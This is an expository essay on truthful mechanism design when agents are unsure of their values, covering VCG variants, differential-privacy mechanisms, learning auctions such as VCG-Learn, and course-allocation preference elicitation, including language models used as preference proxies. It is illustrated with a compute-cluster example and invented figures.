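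|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 to 105 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 90 to 110 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 80 to 120 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50 to 150 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

These figures are floors and are a poor guide to typical results. With two bidders and a δ of 0.2, a coin toss guarantees 0.5 on average, more than the second-price auction's 0.44. But the coin toss always ignores the bids, while the auction comes near its floor only if one team bids the top of its range when its true value is at the bottom, and the other does the reverse. If teams bid the middle of their ranges, the floor for a δ of 0.1 rises from 0.67 to 0.82.

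For several identical items, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, measure the range by its absolute width, w. With m items, the Vickrey mechanism (VCG for identical items) loses at most 2mw of welfare. If ten blocks are for sale and each team knows each block's value to within a width of 10, the loss is at most 200, however many teams bid. They also show that, with n bidders, no mechanism with finitely many strategies can guarantee a loss much below 2mw(1 − 1/n), so the Vickrey mechanism is close to the best available when n is large.

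The negative result about dominant strategies assumes that bidders won't rank two options when which one is better depends on where their true value lies in the range. Chiesa and colleagues note that a bidder who judges each outcome by its worst case has a dominant strategy, which for a single item is to bid the lowest value in the range. A bidder who assigns probabilities to the values in the range can still bid the expected value.

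*Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) extends their results beyond auctions of identical items to any setting in which a single number describes each agent's private value. If a mechanism in such a setting is truthful for agents who know their values, then agents who know only a range will report a value within that range whenever they play an undominated strategy. The result does not cover a team with separate values for forty service levels.

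### Adding noise on purpose

A mechanism can also add its own noise so that no single report affects the outcome much, which leaves agents little to gain by lying. McSherry and Talwar proposed this in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). A mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one agent's report never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε.

The limit on lying follows in two lines. Let P(o) be the probability of outcome o when an agent is honest, P′(o) the probability when it lies, and u(o) its utility, which must not be negative. Then

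Σ u(o) P′(o) ≤ Σ u(o) e^ε P(o) = e^ε × (expected utility from honesty).

At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a lie can raise an agent's expected utility by at most about 10.5%. An agent that expects a utility of 0.60 from honest bidding can't expect more than about 0.66 from lying. This percentage limit doesn't hold if losses are possible, because a lie could then raise an expected utility of zero to a positive value.

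The standard way to build such a mechanism is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar also introduced. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, describes it as follows. The designer gives each outcome a quality score q(o), such as its total reported value, and finds the sensitivity Δ, the most that one report can change any score. The mechanism then picks outcome o with probability proportional to

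exp(ε q(o) / 2Δ).

Suppose 1,000 teams rate five possible times for weekly maintenance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The best time has a total of 700, and the other four have 650 each. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the mechanism picks the best time 75% of the time and loses about 12 points on average, less than 2% of the total. With only 20 teams and the same average ratings, the totals are 14 and 13, and the mechanism picks the best time only 21% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

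Under Roth's general bound, the chosen outcome falls short of the best by more than (2Δ/ε)(ln k + t) with probability at most e^(−t), where k is the number of outcomes. For the five maintenance times, the shortfall is at most about 92 points in 95% of cases. A shortfall of that size is tolerable when the best total is 700, but the bound is useless when the best total is 14. Halving ε roughly halves what a bidder can gain by lying but doubles the bound.

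The same insensitivity limits the damage from honest mistakes, since one team's typing error can't change the probability of any maintenance time by more than 10.5%. But if ten teams misreport together, whether by agreement or because they all used the same faulty spreadsheet, that probability can change by a factor of up to e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7.

Roth also raises the objection that if no report makes much difference, lying is nearly as good as honesty, so bidders have little reason to be honest. His answer is to make only part of the mechanism private. Suppose a company sells software copies that cost nothing to make. It uses the exponential mechanism to choose a single price, with revenue as the quality score, and then sells a copy to each bidder whose report is at least that price. A bidder has little influence over the price. Once the price is set, a false report can only make the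 bidder miss a copy it wants at that price or buy one it doesn't, so honesty is nearly optimal and many lies hurt the bidder.

This auction's revenue loss grows in proportion to log n / ε for n bidders. The best exactly truthful auction that Roth knew of had a loss growing with √n. Ignoring constants, the two losses at ε = 0.1 are 92 and 100 for 10,000 bidders, and 138 and 1,000 for a million, so accepting a small incentive to lie helps revenue mainly in very large markets.

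Differential privacy is a poor basis for allocating a single scarce block. If ten teams make identical reports, at least one has no more than a 10% chance of winning. At ε = 0.1, that team can't raise its chance above about 11% by changing its report, however much it needs the block. Dominant-strategy mechanisms have nearly the same problem when bidders know only a range for their own values.

### Matching the rule to the uncertainty

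| What agents are unsure of | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Their own private value, with known probabilities | Second-price or VCG, with expected values as reports | Risk-averse agents report less |
| Their own private value, which they can investigate at a cost | VCG with assigned investigators, or an ascending auction | Duplicated or missing investigations |
| Facts that others hold, one number per agent | A price calculated from the others' reports | An honest winner can lose money through a rival's error |
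| Facts that others hold, several per agent | Final payments after the results are known | Careless reports of results |
| Everything except a range | Second-price, or a randomised rule if δ is known and the worst case matters | The guarantee falls quickly as ranges widen |
| A shared choice among many agents, any of whom may lie | The exponential mechanism | Nearly random choices in small groups |

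An operator can use records of past auctions to check whether private values are a reasonable assumption. If they are, and teams report their expected values, then rivals' bids should not improve a prediction of what a team's block turned out to be worth beyond what the team's own report provides. If rivals' bids do improve the prediction, the teams either have information that matters to one another or have misjudged how their estimates compare with everyone else's. Correcting the estimates better would fix the second problem, so the operator should try that before giving up VCG.

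## Learning values over repeated rounds

A one-time auction has to rely on what the teams already know. A cluster hands out blocks every night, so a team can learn what a block is worth by using one, and the operator can collect the results. Learning this way means that on some nights the blocks go to the wrong teams, and it gives teams many more chances to mislead the operator.

In the model of Kandasamy and colleagues, each round goes as follows:

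1. The operator chooses an outcome and charges each agent a price.
2. Each agent experiences its allocation and sees a noisy reward.
3. Each agent reports a reward, truthfully or not.
4. The operator adds the reports to its records and starts the next round.

Values lie between 0 and 1 and stay the same in every round. An agent only needs a measurement of how the last round went, which a script could send, and doesn't have to predict its own value. An agent that already knows its values can submit them once, as a bid, before the first round.

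Kandasamy and colleagues compare the results with a VCG mechanism that knew every value from the start. After T rounds there are three regrets:

- welfare regret = T·V(ω*) − Σ V(ωₜ)
- agent i's regret = T·uᵢ* − Σ uᵢₜ
- seller's regret = T·u₀* − Σ u₀ₜ

Here ω* is the best outcome, ωₜ is the outcome in round t, uᵢ* is agent i's gain per round under VCG, uᵢₜ is its actual gain in round t, and the subscript 0 stands for the seller. Prices only move money between the parties, so the seller's regret and the agents' regrets add up to the welfare regret. A mechanism could therefore pick nearly perfect outcomes, and so have low welfare regret, while badly overcharging the agents. Kandasamy and colleagues track the largest of the seller's regret, the agents' combined regret, and n times the welfare regret, where n is the number of agents.

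They prove that for any mechanism there are cases in which this largest number averages at least (n − 1)^(4/3) T^(2/3) / 50, even if every agent is honest. In many learning problems without prices, regret grows only as √T. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, which average 0.01 and 0.001 per round.

### Why prices are harder to learn than outcomes

In the example with two overnight blocks, where A's job is worth 10 and B's and C's are worth 7 and 5, the best outcome is to serve B and C every night. The operator then gets plenty of data on B and C but none on A, whose value determines both prices (10 − 5 for B and 10 − 7 for C).

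To learn A's value, the operator has to run A's job, which costs 2 in welfare each time. If one night's reading has a standard deviation of 3, the average of m readings is typically off by 3/√m, and the error goes into both prices on every other night. Over a million nights, the costs are roughly these (my figures are invented, as before):

| Nights given to A | Welfare lost | Typical total error in B's and C's payments |
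|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 190,000 |
| 13,000 | 26,000 | 53,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 19,000 |

The sum is smallest at about 13,000 nights. If the cluster ran eight times as long, the best number of trials and both terms in the sum would rise only fourfold, because 8^(2/3) is 4.

The proof uses the same conflict by setting up two problems that differ only in outcomes that are never the best choice but that determine the prices. If the operator seldom tries those outcomes, it can't tell which problem it faces and will set the wrong prices in one of them. If it tries them often, it loses welfare.

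The bound applies to the average of the largest regret, so it does not imply that any particular party must lose on average. If the operator's estimate of A is as likely to be high as low, the errors may cancel over many clusters. In any one cluster, though, either the teams pay too much or the operator receives too little.

### How VCG-Learn works

Kandasamy and colleagues also present an algorithm, VCG-Learn, whose regret grows at the T^(2/3) rate, up to logarithmic factors. It runs in brackets. Bracket q starts with K exploration rounds, in which every agent tries every allocation at least once and pays nothing, followed by about (5/6)K√q rounds of normal operation. K is 40 for forty service levels if any number of teams can have the same level at once, and 10 for ten teams that compete for one block. The normal phase gets longer with each bracket, so exploration becomes rarer. With K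 = 5, exploration takes up about 22% of the first 1,000 rounds and 2.5% of the first million.

For each agent and allocation, the operator averages the reported rewards and puts an interval around the average, with a half-width of

σ √[(5 ln(t − qK + 1) + 2 ln|S|) / N],

where σ measures the noise, |S| is the number of possible allocations and N is the number of reports in the average. The interval narrows as reports come in. The logarithm of the round number, t, widens it very slowly, so that the chance of the true value lying outside keeps falling.

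In normal operation, the operator picks the outcome with the highest total when every value is at the top of its interval. This gives outcomes with little data the benefit of the doubt. It then charges VCG prices, but has to decide which end of the intervals to use for those. Suppose all three teams' values are known to within 1 either way:

| | Middle of the intervals | In the seller's favour | In the agents' favour |
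|---|---|---|---|
| B pays | 10 − 5 = 5 | 11 − 4 = 7 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| C pays | 10 − 7 = 3 | 11 − 6 = 5 | 9 − 8 = 1 |

Whether prices favour the seller or the agents doesn't affect who gets the blocks. B and C gain nothing if prices are set in the seller's favour, but setting them in the agents' favour can produce negative prices. If the intervals were 3 either way, B would pay 7 − 8 = −1, so the operator would pay B to take a block.

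### Truthfulness against participation

A second setting controls whether the operator uses only the reports from exploration rounds (*explore-then-commit*) or all reports (*optimistic*).

| | Explore-then-commit | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on an agent's total gain from lying | T^(2/3), whatever the others do | n·T^(2/3), if the others' reports follow a fixed pattern |
| Bound on an honest agent's total loss | T^(2/3) | √T |

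The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and the losses in the second row are n times larger under prices in the seller's favour. Using every report improves the estimates, so the operator is less likely to charge a team more than its block is worth, and the team has less reason to leave. But it also gives more influence to a team that lies. Under explore-then-commit, the schedule alone determines what data the operator collects about each team. Under the optimistic setting, a report in one round affects who gets a block in the next, and so whose value the operator learns about.

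Suppose the operator sets prices in the agents' favour, and C exaggerates early on so that B and C keep beating A. The operator then has few readings of A's job, so A's interval stays wide and its lower end stays low. C's price depends on that lower end, so it stays low too. The exploration rounds limit this effect by adding readings of A whatever C reports.

An agent can also gain by lying under explore-then-commit. Suppose a block is worth 5 to C, but its first free trial falls on a bad night and returns only 2. If C reports 2, the operator serves A until the next exploration phase. If C suspects bad luck and reports 5 instead, which is false but closer to the block's actual value, it wins a block and gains 2 a night. Such lies work best early, when each report makes up a large share of the average.

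Kandasamy and colleagues call a mechanism *asymptotically truthful* if an agent's total gain from lying grows more slowly than T, so that the gain per round shrinks towards zero. The total itself may grow forever. They argue that agents will be honest when lying gains them next to nothing, especially if they don't know their own values. That seems reasonable for a long enough run, but the run may have to be very long. Their bound for explore-then-commit is

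10σ √(ln(|S|T)) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) + 4.

With σ = 0.5 and five allocations that take five rounds to explore, the bound on gains from lying stays above 1 per round, the most any allocation can be worth, until about round 26,000. A cluster that allocates blocks nightly would take 71 years to reach that round, and one that allocates processor time every minute would take 18 days. Actual gains may be far smaller, but the operator of the nightly cluster has no guarantee that they are.

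Teams that know their values are better off bidding. Under explore-then-commit, an honest bid is exactly optimal. When prices favour the agents, an honest bidder never loses money in either setting.

### A small simulation

Kandasamy and colleagues tested all four combinations of settings on ten agents who competed for one item over 3,000 rounds. The agents' values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and the noise was large compared with the differences between those values. The optimistic setting gave lower regret on every measure shown, averaged over 50 runs. As expected, the agents and the seller each did better when prices were set in their favour.

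The nine agents who would never win under VCG had negative regret, because they received the item free during exploration. By the algorithm's schedule, about 580 of the 3,000 rounds were exploration, so the seller gave up 19% of the revenue VCG would have earned, before counting any pricing errors. The simulation measured regret but did not test how much an agent could gain by lying, so the case for explore-then-commit depends on the theory.

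### Other divisions of knowledge

VCG-Learn is for an operator who knows nothing about agents' values and must rely on their reports. Researchers have studied several related problems, which differ in what is unknown and who learns it.

| Setting | Unknown at the start | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| VCG-Learn | Each agent's value for each allocation | The operator, from agents' reports |
| Pay-per-click auction | How often users click each advertisement | The platform, from clicks it sees |
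| Dynamic mechanism with a known prior | Each agent's current value | The agent, which then reports it |
| Learning to bid | The bidder's own value | The bidder, from items it wins |
| Adaptive mechanism | How agents' observations are related | The designer, from agents' reports |
| Calibrated mechanism | A fact that the designer already knows | The agents, from their allocations |

### When the platform can see the clicks

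*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies an auction in which each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it and bids once. In each round, the platform shows one advertisement and records whether the user clicks. It collects payments at the end. Advertisers can therefore lie only about the value of a click.

Even so, truthfulness is expensive. Babaioff and colleagues want honesty to be optimal for every possible pattern of clicks. The payment is then essentially fixed by a classical formula. If c(u) is the number of clicks an advertiser would have received with a bid of u, an advertiser that bids b must pay

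b·c(b) − ∫₀ᵇ c(u) du.

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click and gets 100 clicks, and would have got the same 100 with any bid above 60 cents and none with a lower bid. It should pay 60 cents per click, or $60 in total. But to find the 60-cent threshold, the platform has to know how many clicks other advertisements would have got if it had shown them instead, which it never observed.

A deterministic mechanism can avoid this only by separating the rounds it learns from and the rounds it allocates by bid. If a click in some round could change an advertiser's later showings, that advertiser must not be able to win the round by raising its bid. The platform therefore has to test the advertisements without regard to the bids, then stop learning from clicks in the remaining rounds. With two advertisers, welfare regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), compared with about √T for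 an ordinary learning algorithm. With more than two, the proof also requires that changing one advertiser's bid never moves a showing between two others.

The gap is wider when one advertisement is clearly the best. An ordinary algorithm soon identifies it, and its regret then grows only with the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. A truthful deterministic mechanism with worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) has regret of nearly that order even in these easy cases, because it can't stop testing early.

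Devanur and Kakade, in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, obtain the same rate for the revenue lost relative to VCG payments. This rate depends on advertisers planning ahead. Feng, Liaw and Zhou, in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, obtain a revenue regret of √T when each advertiser cares only about the current round.

### Buying back the difference with random refunds

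*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) shows how to avoid the T^(2/3) limit on welfare. The platform keeps each bid unchanged with probability 1 − μ and otherwise replaces it with a random lower one. It runs the auction once on the resulting bids and charges each advertiser its original bid per click. If the platform lowered an advertiser's bid, it also refunds that advertiser 1/μ times the charge. The random lower bid samples one point of the integral, and the factor of 1/μ compensates for how rarely the platform lowers a bid.

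In the 60-cent example with μ = 1%, the advertiser usually pays $100 for its 100 clicks and gains nothing. About once in 250 runs, the platform lowers the advertiser's bid but keeps it above 60 cents. The advertiser then gets its clicks and a $10,000 refund, so it receives $9,900 net. The average payment is about $60, as the formula requires.

For every pattern of clicks, honest bidding gives an advertiser the highest average payoff over the platform's own random draws, and an honest advertiser never loses money. The method requires a learning algorithm in which a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's clicks. Babaioff and colleagues construct one with a welfare regret of about √T.

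The drawback is that payments vary widely. With two advertisers and a million rounds, μ would have to be about 0.0005 to keep the altered bids from adding more than √T to the regret, and the occasional refund would be 2,000 times the value of the clicks. Babaioff and colleagues cite a later proof that no general method of this kind can achieve a better trade-off between payment variability and lost performance. An advertiser that dislikes risk would also have a reason to bid less, since it nearly always pays its full bid.

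The result doesn't contradict the lower bound for VCG-Learn. It relies on a different source of data, and Kandasamy and colleagues point out that the result covers only welfare regret and leaves the agents' and seller's regrets unbounded. A mechanism that only has to get payments right on average can avoid the high-regret trials, but the agents and seller then bear the payment errors in each run.

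### When everyone knows the prior

Economists usually assume the designer knows more at the start. In the dynamic pivot mechanism of Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) and the team mechanism of Athey and Segal (2013), agents receive new private information over time and report it. The designer knows the probabilities that govern this information, and so can calculate in advance what an experiment is worth.

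Suppose one block is available on each of two nights. The block is worth 6 a night to A and either 1 or 9 a night to C, with equal probability. C can learn its value only by using the block. C's average value is 5, so a one-night auction would choose A. Over two nights, it is better to try C first, then keep C if its value is 9 and switch to A if it is 1. The first night yields 5 on average and the second yields 7.5, for a total of 12.5, compared with 12 if A gets both nights.

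The dynamic pivot mechanism charges C for the value the others lose, now and in later rounds, because C takes part. On the first night C pays 6, the value A loses by going without, so C expects to lose 1. On the second night, C wins if its value is 9, again pays 6, and gains 3. C's expected total gain over the two nights is 0.5, which equals what it adds to welfare, so it is willing to pay for the trial and report the result honestly.

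The team mechanism instead pays each agent the total value the others receive, so each agent's payoff rises and falls with total welfare. Athey and Segal also give a version in which the payments sum to zero.

Both depend on the prior. If C's chance of a 9 were 40%, the trial plan would yield 11.4, and A should have the block on both nights. An operator who wrongly assumed even odds would run the trial and lose 0.6 on average. The main argument for using VCG-Learn, despite its slower and weaker guarantees, is that it doesn't require a prior. An operator with good records of similar teams may not need VCG-Learn.

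### Bidders who learn for themselves

The operator could also keep an ordinary second-price auction and leave the learning to the teams. Kandasamy and colleagues describe two papers that take this approach, by Weed and colleagues (2016) and Feng and colleagues (2018). Both keep the auction rule fixed and measure the regret of the learning bidder, who must bid before each round, against a bidder who knew the true values.

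A learner that always bids the average of its past rewards can get stuck bidding too low. Suppose C bids this way and faces a price of 3 every night for a block worth 5, with the same noise as before. About one time in four, its first reward is below 3. C then bids too little to win, gets no more data, and forgoes a gain of 2 every night from then on. To avoid this, C can bid more than its average while it has few readings and reduce the excess as they accumulate. C loses little by doing this because its bid doesn't set the price it pays.

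When bidders experiment with their bids to learn their values, others may lose money. In the example with two blocks, B pays 10 minus C's report. If C bids 8 instead of 5 in order to learn, B's payment falls from 5 to 2, and the operator loses the difference. Learning by bidders also requires more of them than VCG-Learn does, which is a drawback if they are unsophisticated.

### Learning how to pay for honest reports

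In all these auctions, the designer knows from the start which payment rule would make honesty optimal, even if it lacks the data to calculate the payments. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where the designer doesn't know the rule. A designer pays people to label images and can't check the labels. Looking at an image takes a worker effort, c, and a worker may lie or guess. The designer compares each worker's label with another's and pays according to whether the two labels match.

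The right payment depends on how strongly honest workers' labels are correlated. Suppose there are two equally common labels, both workers are right 90% of the time, and the effort cost c is 0.1. Honest workers then agree 82% of the time. If the designer pays 5/32 for agreement and charges 5/32 for disagreement, an honest worker earns (0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1 on average, just enough to cover the effort, and a guesser earns nothing on average. But if the workers are right only 80% of the time, honest work earns 0.056, which is less than the effort cost. If the designer pays and charges 1 instead, honest work is worthwhile at any accuracy above about 66%, but at 90% accuracy the designer spends 0.64 per label instead of 0.1.

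The designer must learn the joint distribution of the workers' observations. It first buys some true labels from an expert and pays workers for matching them. It then estimates the distribution from past reports, adds a safety margin to the payments to cover estimation error, and reduces the margin as data accumulate. With N workers over T rounds, the total paid above the minimum grows in proportion to N√T, up to logarithmic factors, and no mechanism that keeps workers honest with high probability can do better in the worst case.

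The rate is √T rather than T^(2/3) because learning requires no separate exploration. Han and colleagues note that honest workers produce the same data whatever the payments are. The cluster operator, however, has to run the wrong job to learn A's value.

Han and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of three workers labeling a million images with an accuracy of about 70%. The simulated workers were always honest, and the researchers calculated afterwards what lying or guessing would have earned. They found no case in which either would have left a worker better off. Buying true labels took up roughly the first 100,000 rounds. At the simulated price of 3 per label, this cost about 300,000, a third of the 900,000 needed to cover the workers' effort.

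The guarantee also assumes that workers care only about the current round. A worker who planned ahead might distort the estimates to raise later payments, the same behaviour VCG-Learn has to deal with.

### When agents learn what the designer knows

Learning can also work against the designer. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026), the designer knows a fact, called the state, and uses it in a mechanism that stays the same from round to round. Agents know their own types, such as how much they value a good, but not the state. They work out the state from what they receive and pay.

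In their example, demand is low or high with equal probability, and a buyer's value is ½ or 1. The value is 1 with probability one third when demand is low and two thirds when it is high. A seller who knows the demand could give the good away when it is low and charge 1.5 when it is high. With either value, a buyer who doesn't know the demand expects to pay exactly what the good is worth to it, so it agrees to take part and the seller earns 0.75 on average. This works only once, because a buyer who has paid 1.5 knows that demand is high and won't take part again.

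Doval and Smolin require that agents still have reason to participate and be honest after they have learned all they can from their own allocations. If agents' values don't depend directly on the state, the designer's best option is then to reveal the state and run the best mechanism for it. Here that means charging ½ when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earns 0.58. They also show that when a single, infinitely patient agent plays the same mechanism forever, the designer can achieve exactly what this requirement allows.

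A designer who adjusts the mechanism to an agent's history can punish the agent if its reports, over time, occur in the wrong proportions. The history doesn't help the designer hide the state, and when payments are possible, the punishments don't help the designer either.

In the cluster, an operator who knows that next quarter will be quiet can't profit from the secret indefinitely if its prices depend on it. But the result describes what agents eventually learn, not how quickly, and a team that sees one noisy bill a month may take most of the quarter to learn that it is quiet.

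## Collecting preferences from people who make mistakes

A team that uses a block tonight can report its value tomorrow, but a student choosing courses can't learn this way because each semester happens only once. If a university offers 25 courses and a student takes five, the student has to describe preferences over 53,130 possible schedules before trying any of them. Values for single courses are not enough, since two courses may cover the same material or be worth more together.

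### What students report and what they choose

Universities generally don't let students pay for course seats, which rules out VCG. Without money, the only mechanisms that are both efficient and truthful in dominant strategies are dictatorships, such as letting students choose one after another from whatever is left. Course Match, which Eric Budish and three colleagues designed, satisfies these properties only approximately in order to be fairer. It gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and searches for prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats. Each student then gets the best schedule they can afford, according to their reported preferences. In a large university, one student's report hardly affects the prices, so honest reporting is close to optimal.

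Students report their preferences on an electronic form. They can give each course a value from 0 to 100 and adjust the value of any pair of courses by up to 200 points either way. A schedule is worth the sum of its courses' values plus the adjustments for any pairs it contains.

Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested whether students could use such a form in a laboratory experiment before Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, adopted Course Match. About 20 students at a time reported their preferences over 25 courses, received a schedule of up to five, and then chose directly between that schedule and several others. A choice contradicted the form if the student preferred the schedule that ranked lower under their reported preferences.

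According to the summary in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022), students on average gave values for only half of the courses and adjusted 1.08 of the 300 possible pairs. The median student adjusted none. Students' choices between two schedules agreed with their forms in 84.4% of comparisons. In the other 15.6%, the median gap between the schedules' values on the form was 13%.

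Course Match still did better than the points auction that Wharton was using. 42.4% of students preferred their Course Match schedule, 31.8% preferred their auction schedule, and the rest were indifferent. Students also thought Course Match was fairer. Budish and Kessler concluded that students could report their preferences "accurately enough to realize the efficiency and fairness benefits". That is a fairly low standard, since only 57% of students with a preference favoured Course Match, and a mechanism can do better than a poor alternative while still losing a lot of welfare to reporting errors.

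The 15.6% is also not quite the form's error rate, because some of the direct choices may have been wrong. If students chose wrongly 5% of the time, independently of the errors on their forms, the forms would be wrong in about 12% of comparisons. If they chose wrongly 10% of the time, the forms would be wrong in 7%. The 15.6% is a share of comparisons, and each student made several, so it does not mean that 16% of students would have preferred another schedule, although Soumalias and colleagues describe it that way at one point.

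The form may also suit some students better than others. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) suggests that undergraduates may need a different form.

### Correcting the form with comparison questions

Soumalias and colleagues keep the form but add questions that are easier to answer. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. Each student fills in the usual form.
2. A separate model for each student, trained on the form, predicts the value of any schedule.
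3. The mechanism calculates provisional prices, which show what each student can probably afford.
4. It asks the student questions of the form "Do you prefer schedule A or schedule B?" and retrains the model on the answers.
5. It uses the models to calculate the final prices and schedules.

Students may answer as many questions as they like, or none, in which case the mechanism uses only their forms.

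In an example from the paper, a student wants two of four courses and can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Apparent best pair | True value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| Model after one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
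| Model after two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

The first question compares the two pairs of courses that the form ranks highest, 2 and 4 against 1 and 4. The student prefers 1 and 4, so the model raises its value for course 1 and lowers it for course 2. The second compares 1 and 4 with 1 and 3, and the answer corrects the order of courses 3 and 4. The model's values are still wrong, but it now ranks the affordable pairs correctly, which is enough to pick the right one.

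With more courses, the choice of questions matters. The mechanism keeps a sorted list of the schedules a student has already compared. It then picks the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value among those not on the list, and the student compares it with one near the middle of the list. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions for the new schedule. After 25 questions, the list contains at least ten schedules, and its order gives the student's preference for at least 45 pairs.

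Soumalias and colleagues give the form less weight than the answers. They first train the model on the form with a strong complexity penalty, which works somewhat like shrinkage, and then adjust it to the answers with a much weaker penalty.

They tested the mechanism on simulated students, whose mistakes they set to resemble those in Budish and Kessler's experiment. In the main setting, simulated students left out about half of their course values, starting with the lowest, and the values they did report had random errors with a standard deviation of 23 points. There were 100 students, 25 courses and 25% more seats than the students wanted in total. These are averages over 500 runs, as percentages of the average student's value when the mechanism knows everyone's full preferences:

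| Mechanism | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Course Match, full preferences | 100.0 | 73.1 |
| Course Match, form without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Course Match, form with mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| The same with 1 question | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| The same with 10 questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| The same with 20 questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| The same with 10 questions about random schedules | 79.9 | 42.2 |
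| Students choose in random order, form with mistakes | 76.5 | 30.3 |

The average student loses only 1.2 points because of the form's limited vocabulary, but 19.5 because of mistakes in filling it in. Asking ten well-chosen questions recovers 8.3 of those points, while asking ten random ones recovers almost none.

Soumalias and colleagues point out that asking ten questions helps more than switching from random order to Course Match, which adds 2.8 points. But their simulated version of random order also relies on the faulty forms. In practice, students can choose directly from the remaining courses when their turn comes. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) lists this as an advantage of the method, because students don't have to report their full preferences. The simulation therefore probably makes random order look worse than it is, although students late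 in the order would still do badly.

In these results, only the error rates come from real students. The simulated students answered every comparison question correctly, and Soumalias and colleagues report that the gains remain high even when many answers are wrong. But the questions tend to compare two good schedules, which a real student may find hard to rank. In the simulation, the model correctly predicted only 50–60% of the answers, so the questions were informative for the model, but this figure does not measure how difficult they would be for a person. Soumalias and colleagues leave a trial at a university to future work.

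In another simulation, only one student answered questions. After answering ten, this student preferred the new schedule in 78.5% of cases and the old one in 10.4%. When the new schedule was worse, it was worse by 8.9% on average.

A single model for all students might learn from fewer answers. Soumalias and colleagues rejected it because students could then influence the mechanism's estimates of each other's preferences. Students would also have a reason to answer late, after others had improved the model.

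### Asking bidders about bundles

The same approach works in combinatorial auctions, where bidders want combinations of items. Ten different blocks form 1,023 possible bundles, too many for a team to value individually. Soumalias and colleagues credit Brero, Lubin and Seuken with the first practical combinatorial auction that learned a model of each bidder and used it to choose questions. They report that a later version of that auction was more efficient than the combinatorial clock auction, a widely used format.

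In the cluster, the operator of such an auction could start by asking each team to value a few bundles. It would fit a model to each team's answers and find the division of the blocks with the highest predicted total value. It would then ask each team to value its bundle in that division, refit the models and search again. Because of the optimizer's curse, predictions for the chosen bundles are likely to be too high, and asking about those bundles corrects the errors that most affect the division.

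As in repeated auctions, the harder part is setting VCG prices, which depend on bundles that nobody receives. In the earlier example, the pair of blocks is worth 10 to A, and single blocks are worth 7 to B and 5 to C. Suppose the operator has never asked A about the pair, and the model predicts a value of 11.5. B and C still win, but B pays 6.5 instead of 5, and C pays 4.5 instead of 3. If the model predicts 13, A wins and pays 12 for a pair worth 10 to it, even though every team answered honestly.

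The operator can avoid this by basing the final allocation and payments only on values that teams have reported, but a missing report then counts as zero. If nobody has asked A about the pair, the best known use of the blocks without B is C's job, worth 5, so B pays 5 − 5 = 0. Before setting B's price, the operator should therefore look for the best division without B and ask the other teams about their bundles in it, without using B's answers. Otherwise, B could lower its price by steering the operator away from asking A, much as a team in a repeated auction can gain if the operator collects little data on a rival.

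Course Match can use the models to determine the final schedules because its prices are in artificial currency. An error may give a student a worse schedule, but it can't cost them money.

### Language models that answer for people

Even 20 questions take effort, so researchers have tried having language models answer them. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a student writes one description of what they want, such as morning laboratory sessions or two courses that complement each other. A language model then answers comparison questions for the student. Its prompt makes it list the courses in each schedule and consider preferences, complements and substitutes before it chooses, because direct answers were often wrong when the description was long.

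Every language model tested gave the right answer more than 71% of the time. With one description per student, the system raised the value of a student's schedule by 19.3% over the schedule based on the form alone, and students preferred the new schedule in 74% of cases. In the same simulation, the earlier mechanism gained 14.2% when students answered 20 questions themselves.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, because the new system also chose its questions differently and used a different kind of value model. Every course had unlimited seats, so students never competed for places. The students were simulated, and a language model wrote their descriptions from a list of their true values, including complements and substitutes, whereas real students left half of the form blank. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues report that the system also works with shorter and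 less accurate descriptions.

There is a proof that if a proxy is right more than half the time, a student's true values are among those that minimise a particular measure of training error. This helps when mistakes are scattered, because correct answers then outnumber wrong ones for each kind of comparison. It helps less when the proxy consistently misunderstands the student. If a proxy reads "I can manage mornings" as "I want mornings", it may answer most questions correctly but get every comparison that depends on the time of day wrong. A model trained on its answers would learn that the student likes mornings, and asking the proxy more questions would not correct this.

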